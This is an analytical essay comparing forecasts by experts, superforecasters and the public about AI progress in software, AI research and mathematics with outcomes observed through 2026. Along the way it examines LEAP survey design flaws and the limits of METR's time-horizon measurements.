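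The four kinds of expert gave similar answers. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of fields, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This counts against the popular idea that economists are much more skeptical about AI than people in the industry. But groups of about 70 people are too small to reveal modest differences, and the industry group contains few people from the leading labs, who might hold the most optimistic views.

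All the groups expected much less from AI than the heads of AI companies did. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. That May he said unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued.

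The comparison is loose, because the company heads did not answer LEAP's questions and the panelists did not say how much of the slowdown they blamed on AI. The panelists' written reasons help explain the gap. One expert argued that when AI speeds up most of an economic process, the parts it can't do hold the process back more than before, just as a jam in the Suez Canal does more harm when there is more shipping.

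### Uncertainty and disagreement

Across the LEAP questions, individual uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variation in expert forecasts and disagreement between experts for 51%. On the question about work hours, for example, the pooled distribution for 2030 has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, or a variance of 484. Individual uncertainty contributes 53% of this variance, or about 257, and disagreement contributes the remaining 227. Based on the square roots of these two figures, a typical expert is uncertain by about 16 points either way, and the experts' central estimates differ by about 15.

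For the end of 2025, the same calculation gives 4.6 points of individual uncertainty and 3.4 of disagreement. Both are larger for later dates, but disagreement grows faster. In their written reasons, some panelists drew opposite conclusions from the progress since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. One thought it gave no grounds for expecting rapid progress by 2030, while another called it "qualitatively immense" and expected highly autonomous systems. A third dismissed the idea of rapid progress as "unhinged".

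The split also gives an early indication of whether the experts' ranges are wide enough. In the earlier example, two forecasters expect scores of 60 and 80, each with a standard deviation of 10, and the variation splits equally. If their ranges are the right width, their squared errors should average 100 over many such questions. If the outcome is 70, each is wrong by 10 and the average is 100. If it is 80, one is wrong by 20 and the other is right, so the average is 200. Any outcome other than 70 gives an average above 100, so their ranges are wide enough only if the midpoint of their forecasts is always exactly right.

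In larger groups too, individual uncertainty has to make up more than half of the variation unless the group's average forecast is perfect. The experts' share is 49%, which suggests that their ranges are somewhat too narrow, and the public's is only 37%, which suggests considerable overconfidence. This test is rough because the institute estimates each person's full distribution from three percentiles and has to guess the shape of the extremes.

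### Slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030

The main evidence that the panel disagreed with company heads about AI's general abilities came from a question in the first wave. Panelists read three descriptions of what AI can do at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help.
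- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days and write novels that a publisher would accept. Robots can load a dishwasher in any US home as fast as most people.
- **Rapid:** AI is at least as good as every freelance software engineer, writes novels fit for a Pulitzer Prize and completes years of research in days, weeks or months.

The experts' answers averaged 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

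However, the question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030, not how likely each description was. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compares this to an election, where a candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote may have an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal distinguishes three questions a survey could ask: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will choose "rapid". The institute asked for the share, said in a footnote that the question was about the panel's most common choice, and reported the answers as the chance of rapid progress.

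Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She thinks that 80% of panelists would recognize it if it happened, and that 10% would choose "rapid" even if it did not. She should then expect 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%, of panelists to choose "rapid." This is close to her 20% only because of the numbers she started with. If she still expected 80% to recognize rapid progress but 20% to choose it wrongly, she would reach 23% with only a 5% belief in it. If she expected 60% to recognize it and 5% to choose it wrongly, she would reach 23% with a belief of about 33%. Her belief and the share she expects are sure to match only if she expects everyone on the panel to agree and to be right.

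The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores this kind of forecast by its squared error, so the best answer is the average, 24% in the first example. If it used the absolute error, the best answer would be the more likely of the two results, 10%. titotal doubts that many panelists worked any of this out. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misread it.

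The institute responded by correcting its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the rapid description fits best. It defended the design by arguing that a vote can be scored in 2030 even if people still disagree then about how fast progress has been. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that asking about other panelists is useful when someone holds an opinion that no evidence would change. titotal accepts that some questions should be scoreable but recommends also asking directly for the probability of each scenario. This would show whether a panelist who gives a low figure doubts that progress will be rapid or doubts the panel's judgment.

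The corrected 23% is therefore a forecast of a vote, mixed with an unknown number of answers from people who thought they were giving a probability. It still supports the broad conclusion, because three-quarters of the experts answered 30% or less, and on any of the likely readings, that answer means they consider rapid progress less likely than not. But the exact number should not be quoted as a probability. The public's average was higher, at 26%, even though the public expected slower progress on most other questions. This difference doesn't mean much, because members of the public were probably the most likely to misread the question.

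Bouchard's first objection was that even the slow description includes a lot of progress, and that panelists had no option for AI that hardly improves. They may therefore have taken the slow description as the least they should expect and moved their answers upwards. Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. AI's progress since then has made the slow description look less demanding for software, but not for household robots.

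Only a comparison with different descriptions could show whether the descriptions influenced the answers. Bouchard points out that a question's form can have an enormous effect. In an earlier study by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" with examples of rare events. Murphy considers this a problem specific to measuring very small probabilities, and an effect this large probably is.

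Later waves used the scenarios differently, asking experts what would follow if progress were slow or rapid. In Wave 10, the median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). In the previous wave, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

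These answers don't depend on how likely each scenario is, which avoids the earlier confusion. But at most one scenario will occur, so nobody can ever score the forecasts for the others. A single overall forecast also requires the probability of each scenario, which the first wave did not measure.

### Changes between 2025 and 2026

In April and May 2026, the panel again answered a question from the first wave, about nine months after most members had first seen it. The question asks how important AI will have been to society by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster and writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives an expected level for each person.

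| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The table covers only people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters, so a change in membership can't explain the increases. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed half the gap between them. In 2025 their most common first choice was technology of the decade, and by 2026 it was technology of the century.

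Some individual forecasts changed more than the averages did. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by as much. Some of these people may have responded to events in opposite ways, and others may have given a different answer to a vague question nine months later. The panel's average is therefore a much better guide to changing opinion than any one member's answers.

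The small rise of 0.20 in nine months doesn't show that the experts updated too slowly, even though AI improved quickly in that period. They had already expected AI to be about as important as electricity, so they must have expected a good deal of progress, and only progress beyond that should have raised their forecasts. Several more increases in a row would suggest that they had been reacting too little each time, because people who make full use of what they know should be as likely to revise a forecast down as up. No other test is possible for this question, because the institute considers it too subjective ever to resolve.

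Answers to a more concrete question in the same wave suggest that the panel did underestimate the short-term pace. The median expert expected AI to complete software tasks 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours. A new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

### When AI will match superforecasters

The first LEAP questions reached their deadlines at the end of 2025, and the institute intends to compare the accuracy of its groups as more questions are resolved. Its reports on Waves 8 to 10 contain new forecasts but no accuracy scores for earlier ones. However, one capability forecast, about how well AI can forecast, can already be compared with events.

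The institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI systems predict future real-world events. In Wave 5, published in February 2026, panelists predicted when an AI system would beat the benchmark's superforecaster score. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

The institute's summary described superforecasters as the "most bullish" group on automated forecasting. Good Judgment, the company that recruits superforecasters and sells their forecasts, objected. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that many of those who gave early dates did so because they thought the benchmark favored AI. The superforecaster score dates from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions concern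 weather, sports or financial data, which suit a machine that can process many figures.

The institute also tests many systems every two weeks, and one of them may eventually pass the mark by luck. If a slightly weaker system has a 5% chance of passing in each test, the chance of at least one false pass in 20 independent tests is 64%.

The summary correctly said that superforecasters gave the earliest date and that people disagreed about what the achievement would mean, but it left out the reasons for the disagreement, which the full report explained. Without those reasons, a reader could easily mistake a forecast about a benchmark for a forecast that AI would soon match the best human forecasters. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in that distinction, but its criticisms of the benchmark are reasonable.

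ForecastBench compares a single AI system with the median of many superforecasters, as a commenter pointed out on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 update about the benchmark, *How well can large language models predict the future*. This puts AI at a disadvantage, because a median is usually more accurate than most of the individuals behind it. A system that equals the median is probably better than a typical superforecaster working alone.

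The evidence before Wave 5 was mixed. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend in ForecastBench scores and projected that AI would match superforecasters around late 2026. Direct contests gave less reason to expect parity so soon. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly contests between professional forecasters and AI systems, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The professionals were ahead in all four, by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points, so their lead was not shrinking. Several papers had claimed that AI already beat top forecasters, but their tests used past events, and information about the outcomes of such events can leak into an AI system's training data or searches.

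In July 2026, less than five months after publishing the Wave 5 forecasts, the institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, meaning that the difference in scores was not statistically significant. The superforecasters' median still topped the accompanying table. The question was when AI would beat that score, so this result came very close to settling it but did not.

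Contests on Metaculus avoid some of the benchmark's problems, because people and AI systems predict the same events over the same period. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that an AI system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. On August 20, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another, so its success did not depend only on sports and financial data.

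De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks AI is close to them, but warns that the cups are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. Placing high in a cup also depends partly on luck, especially when many systems enter.

If parity counts as reaching the milestone, AI reached it about two years before the superforecasters' median date, four years before the experts' and seven years before the public's. AI had not yet met the stricter standard of being clearly better by August 2026, but even the superforecasters' date looked too late. Silver had predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted one to two years. The institute quoted both predictions in October 2025, nine months before it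 announced parity.

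## Forecasts for software and AI research

AI researchers predicted that progress in programming would come later than it did, even though they write code for a living and were well placed to notice it. The task with the longest forecasting record, which appeared in all three researcher surveys, is writing concise, efficient and readable Python code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. The system would receive only a specification of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work.

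In 2016 the median respondent gave this task even odds by 2026, whether the question asked for years or for probabilities. AI took half that time. By August 2021 OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained on public code, could write short programs like this from a description in English. The median answer in the 2022 survey was still 2025. The October 2023 forecasts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also put the even-odds date in the future, though no later than 2028. Among respondents who gave years, the expected wait had fallen by about two and a half years since 2022, but that change could be chance.

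The one excuse for the later dates is that AI Impacts wrote the question when researchers hoped to build programs that could work out an algorithm from examples. Codex's training data included quicksort many times, so it didn't have to work the algorithm out, and a strict reader might have considered the intended test still unmet. But the wording set no limit on training data, and Levermore counted the task as met in February 2023.

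### The harder tasks added in 2023

Five of the seven tasks added in 2023 concern software or AI research. In each, the system gets a short instruction or a set of specifications and must finish "without more input from humans". Some respondents also forecast when the occupation of AI researcher would become fully automatable.

The survey paper states the year by which forecasters gave a 50% chance of success for only a few of these milestones, and shows the rest on a graph. For the milestones shown only on the graph, the table gives limits on that year, inferred from the paper's ranking.

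| Milestone | What the system must do | Even odds | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment website | Build a site from scratch, including frontend, backend and secure payments | By 2028 | Probably met |
| Fine-tuning | Download an open-source language model and train it further, improving its score on a benchmark chosen beforehand | By 2028 | Met, by early 2026 |
| Security flaw | Find and patch a flaw in open-source software with over 100,000 users | By 2033 | Met, 2025 |
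| Replication | Repeat a study from a leading machine learning conference, to the standard of the ML Reproducibility Challenge | 2035–2047 | Likely, but not shown |
| Research paper | Run a study that helps answer a given question and write it up well enough for a leading conference | 2035–2047 | Unsettled |
| AI researcher | Do the whole job better and more cheaply than people | After 2050 | Not met |

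The forecast for the security flaw task was the worst of the group. Respondents expected it to come last of the 33 tasks they predicted within ten years, after a robot that outruns the fastest people and a program that wins the Putnam competition. In August 2025 DARPA, a US military research agency, held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software and produced patches for 11 of them.

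The fine-tuning task requires only some improvement on the chosen benchmark, which makes it easier than it sounds. PostTrainBench gives an AI agent ten hours and one graphics chip to improve a small open model. By early 2026, agents were raising scores well above those of the untuned models, but not as high as those of the developers' own tuned versions.

For the payment website, security is the hardest requirement to verify. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can create a website and check that all its features work. A test purchase would show that payments go through, but not that they are safe from thieves. Since AI can now find flaws in widely used software, it can probably build a small, secure online shop, but demonstrating this would require an independent security review.

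Whether AI can replicate a machine learning paper depends on what counts as replication. In April 2025, OpenAI's PaperBench tested whether AI agents could reproduce 20 recent papers without the original code, and the best agent earned 21% of the points. Machine learning PhDs earned only 41% on a few of the papers after 48 hours of work, so that test is much harder than the survey's. The ML Reproducibility Challenge accepts reports that test a paper's main claims using the original code. AI agents have improved greatly since early 2025 and can probably do this for many papers, though perhaps not for those that need a lot of computing power.

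The evidence on writing a new paper is weaker. In 2025 a paper written entirely by a system from the company Sakana AI passed peer review at a conference workshop, but workshops accept papers that the main conference would not.

The forecast for AI researchers, which reaches even odds after 2050, contradicts another answer from the same survey. Respondents expected machines to do every task better than people by 2047, and those tasks include AI research. They seem to have considered their own work unusually hard to automate. When asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated, they chose jobs in computing and mathematics more often than any other category.

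Few of them can have held this view firmly. Among respondents who gave years, the expected wait until AI researchers' work could be automated fell by about 22 years between 2022 and 2023, compared with six for surgeons and almost nothing for truck drivers. About 10% of those who saw the question in that wording skipped it, the highest rate in the survey. Such unstable answers are poor evidence for any particular year, but the milestone has not arrived. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026 and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development (METR, 2026).

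### LEAP's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro

In November and December 2025, the LEAP panel predicted the best score AI would achieve on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for 2030. The panel had disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

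The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out in the comments that the test set had only 15 problems. The forecast of 14% therefore amounted to about two problems. When the panel answered, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 later solved five, about three more than forecast.

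Luck matters on such a small test, particularly when the question is about the best score by any model. If ten models each had a 10% chance of solving each problem, there would be an 87% chance that at least one scored 20% or more, but only a 12% chance that one reached 33%. GPT-5.2's result therefore probably reflects real progress, but forecasters should expect the record to rise somewhat even if the models don't improve.

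### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon describes an AI system by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. Forecasters who use it don't have to choose a target score. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Contractors with about five years' relevant experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and analysts fit a logistic curve relating its success rate to task length. In symbols,

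ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives *p* = 0.8.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on two-hour tasks and 1 to 1 on 16-hour tasks, which are three doublings longer, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.6. The model should complete 72% of four-hour tasks, 61% of eight-hour tasks and 39% of 32-hour tasks.

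Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the AI works. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success can differ greatly from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

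### The panel's forecasts of time horizons

In April and May 2026, LEAP panelists predicted the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, and when a model would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The longest 80% horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
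| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already close to the medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

The experts' short-term forecast looks like a continuation of the old trend. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert predicted 2030. The experts either expected progress to slow abruptly after 2026 or did not compare their two answers. The superforecasters' answers were much more consistent with each other. The public's answers imply that the horizon would double within months and then grow less than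 threefold over about a decade.

Extending the trend was also too cautious for 2026. In January, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast the 50% horizon at the end of the year. The best measured horizon was then about five hours, and the trend implied just under 20 by year-end. She chose 24 hours to allow for a possible acceleration, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was unclear how far ahead of the trend the model was. In March, Cotra called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

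### When the long tasks ran out

The interval was so wide because METR had too few tasks that the best models failed. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In January METR (2026) had expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In the invented example above, doubling the horizon from 16 to 32 hours would raise the success rate on 16-hour tasks from 50% to 61%. Even a success rate measured on 31 tasks has a standard error of about nine points, so the test could barely detect that increase.

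In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

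METR published a broader set of tests in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports public models' results on abilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the update as adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

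One reanalysis suggests that the growth rate is better established than any single horizon. METR's original method treats human task times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 3.1-hour result anywhere between 1.3 and 7.1 hours. The LEAP questions are unaffected only because they are about METR's published figures.

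Even when the doubling time is steady, some doublings can represent more progress than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than those that take two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line that includes the easier range may make later growth look more certain than it is.

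### Clean tasks and real work

Anthropic's own figures suggest that AI now does much of the work of building AI. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing cited by Infobae in October (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

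These figures measure different things, and the smaller one is more relevant to the occupation of AI researcher. A model can write nearly all the code while engineers decide what it should write and whether to accept it. Even the 26% covers work done under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Still, such a large rise in six months is hard to reconcile with a typical forecast that researchers' jobs would be safe until after 2050.

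METR had unusual access when it studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Newsroom America, METR found that the pace of AI progress there may have doubled. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

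A small experiment provides more open evidence that newer models help researchers. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours making a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models on one task, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it, or how much faster a whole research program would go.

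The usual objection to forecasts based on benchmarks is that the tasks are much cleaner than real work, and METR agrees. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. Its two-hour tasks are also ones that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project might need much less time. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

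Tests closer to real work support the objection. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the coding company Cognition, grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored highest among the models compared, at 49.1%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

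The writer Ramez Naam makes the most dramatic version of the argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared data published by OpenAI and Google on how their models perform on work inside the companies with time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models on September 1, 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours. By Naam's ratios, the companies' own figures were about 12 and 9 minutes.

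The gap is probably real but exaggerated. Naam compares internal results with an extrapolation, because METR's tasks could no longer measure such long horizons. Employees who know a project also finish its tasks faster than METR's contractors would, so the same work counts as a shorter task. Finally, some real requests are impossible for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, such as missing files or permissions, an objection Naam discusses.

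Impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose that 15% of the requests received at work by the invented model, which completes 80% of two-hour tasks, are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, it must complete 94% of the possible ones. On its curve, it reaches that rate only for tasks of about 15 minutes or less, so its measured horizon falls by a factor of eight with no change in ability. That would explain a good part of a 33-fold gap, but not all of it.

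The objection is strongest against anyone who equates an eight-hour horizon with a working day of an employee's job. It does little to defend the survey respondents and panelists who predicted dates that were too late, because most of their questions concerned tasks with results that a computer can check, such as writing quicksort, improving a benchmark score and solving contest problems. An AI researcher's job also includes choosing which questions are worth studying, and the models were weakest at that kind of judgment in METR's November tests.

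## Forecasts for mathematics and science

AI researchers expected slow progress in mathematics, even though computers can check proofs, just as they can check most programming tasks. Their long-range forecasts have been off by more years in mathematics than in any other field. In October 2023 their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem by 2050, but an AI system solved one in September 2026.

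### The researcher surveys

The 2016 survey included two purely mathematical tasks. One was to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a six-hour, 12-problem contest for North American undergraduates. The other was to choose and prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, "routinely and autonomously". Levermore lists the median dates for a 50% chance as 2051 for the contest and 2066 for the theorems. Respondents who gave probabilities gave each task a 5% chance within ten years.

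In 2023 the combined forecast for the theorems was 22 years, or 2045, according to the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The forecast for the Putnam was at least an even chance by 2033. The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had brought many language forecasts forward but hardly affected these two. Among respondents who gave years, the expected wait for the theorems was the same in 2023 as in 2022, while the wait for the Putnam fell by about three years, which could easily be chance.

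The 2023 survey also added a harder task, in which an AI system receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems and must solve one "without more input from humans". The survey's example was the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. The combined forecast was 27 years, or 2050.

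That is three years after the same survey's date for high-level machine intelligence, when machines would do every task better than human workers. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, because hardly any human worker can solve a Millennium problem. But mathematicians sometimes solve long-standing problems, and the question allowed lists of less famous ones. Respondents probably judged the task by how hard it is for people and didn't compare it with their other answers.

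### The Putnam and FrontierMath

AI passed the Putnam milestone at the end of 2025. In November the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best student scored 90. The solutions had been public for almost a year, so some of them might have been in the model's training data.

The contest of December 6, 2025 gave better evidence, because its problems were new. A system from the company Axiom proved all 12 in Lean, a programming language that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. It needed more than the students' six hours for some of them, but the survey set no time limit. The milestone came about 25 years before the median forecast in the 2016 survey, and more than five years before the date by which respondents gave it a 10% chance.

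LEAP, the expert panel that began in 2025, predicted AI scores on FrontierMath. Murphy and colleagues write that the benchmark's problems might take a doctoral student several days. For its three easier tiers, the median expert predicted a score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. About 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90%.

*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, the hardest tier, which the forecast didn't cover. The best score on Tier 4 had been about 5% in July 2025. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated. A model that solves nearly every Tier 4 problem should also solve three-quarters of the easier ones, so AI almost certainly reached the score experts had forecast for 2030 about four years early.

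The best score at the end of 2025 was about 41%, almost exactly what the AI Digest respondents had predicted. To reach 75% in 2030, scores would have to rise by about seven points a year, less than half the pace of 2025. LEAP's later forecasts of time horizons implied a similar slowdown.

### LEAP on the Millennium Prize problems

Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and the public for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. The experts' median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the other two groups gave similar answers (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, a quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

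The optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem. One of the more skeptical experts cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

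Panelists also disagreed about what to conclude from AI's results on easier problems. Optimists pointed to gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and rising FrontierMath scores. One mathematician replied that the olympiad gives gifted teenagers an afternoon to solve problems with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Others noted that AI still solved fewer than 10% of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems. Many pessimists thought that language models could only recombine known methods, and that solving a Millennium problem would require a new kind of AI.

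Some of the pessimists relied on history, noting that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. If mathematicians working without AI continued at that rate, the chance of another solution would be 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The experts' median forecasts for AI are almost the same as the first two figures, though this may be a coincidence.

The superforecaster Dan Mayland, who also worked on LEAP, explained his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He thought the historical rate was even lower than one in 25 years, because the problems are about a century old on average. But after considering whether Hassabis's statement was exaggerated, he gave it more weight than the historical rate, and he expected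 very powerful AI by 2040.

Mayland also tried to allow for Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. A problem that looks nearly impossible to a person might be solvable with enough computation. He thought he was more likely to have underestimated progress than overestimated it.

His figure for 2027 was very low because LEAP would count a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute said so. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A solution therefore had to be in print by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. The institute announced the award for the Poincaré conjecture about seven years after the solution was published.

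### The proofs of September to November 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Millennium problem about them asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that it can, presented in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) together with a Lean version. The Clay Institute poses the problem as four alternative statements, and OpenAI's system proved the two that amount to disproving smoothness.

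The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that on September 1, after rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. As many as 10,000 copies of the model worked at once for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, at a cost of millions of dollars. The Lean verification took another 17 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. A week before the result, OpenAI's own staff, who had access to the model, would apparently have given a low probability of solving any of the problems.

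Hassabis's forecast was more accurate. His deadline of a year and a half expired in July 2026, and about two months later a rival company solved the problem that press reports had linked to his statement. The panelists who dismissed the statement as corporate talk would have done better to take it seriously. But this is one success, and other company heads' forecasts, such as those about unemployment, are still unresolved.

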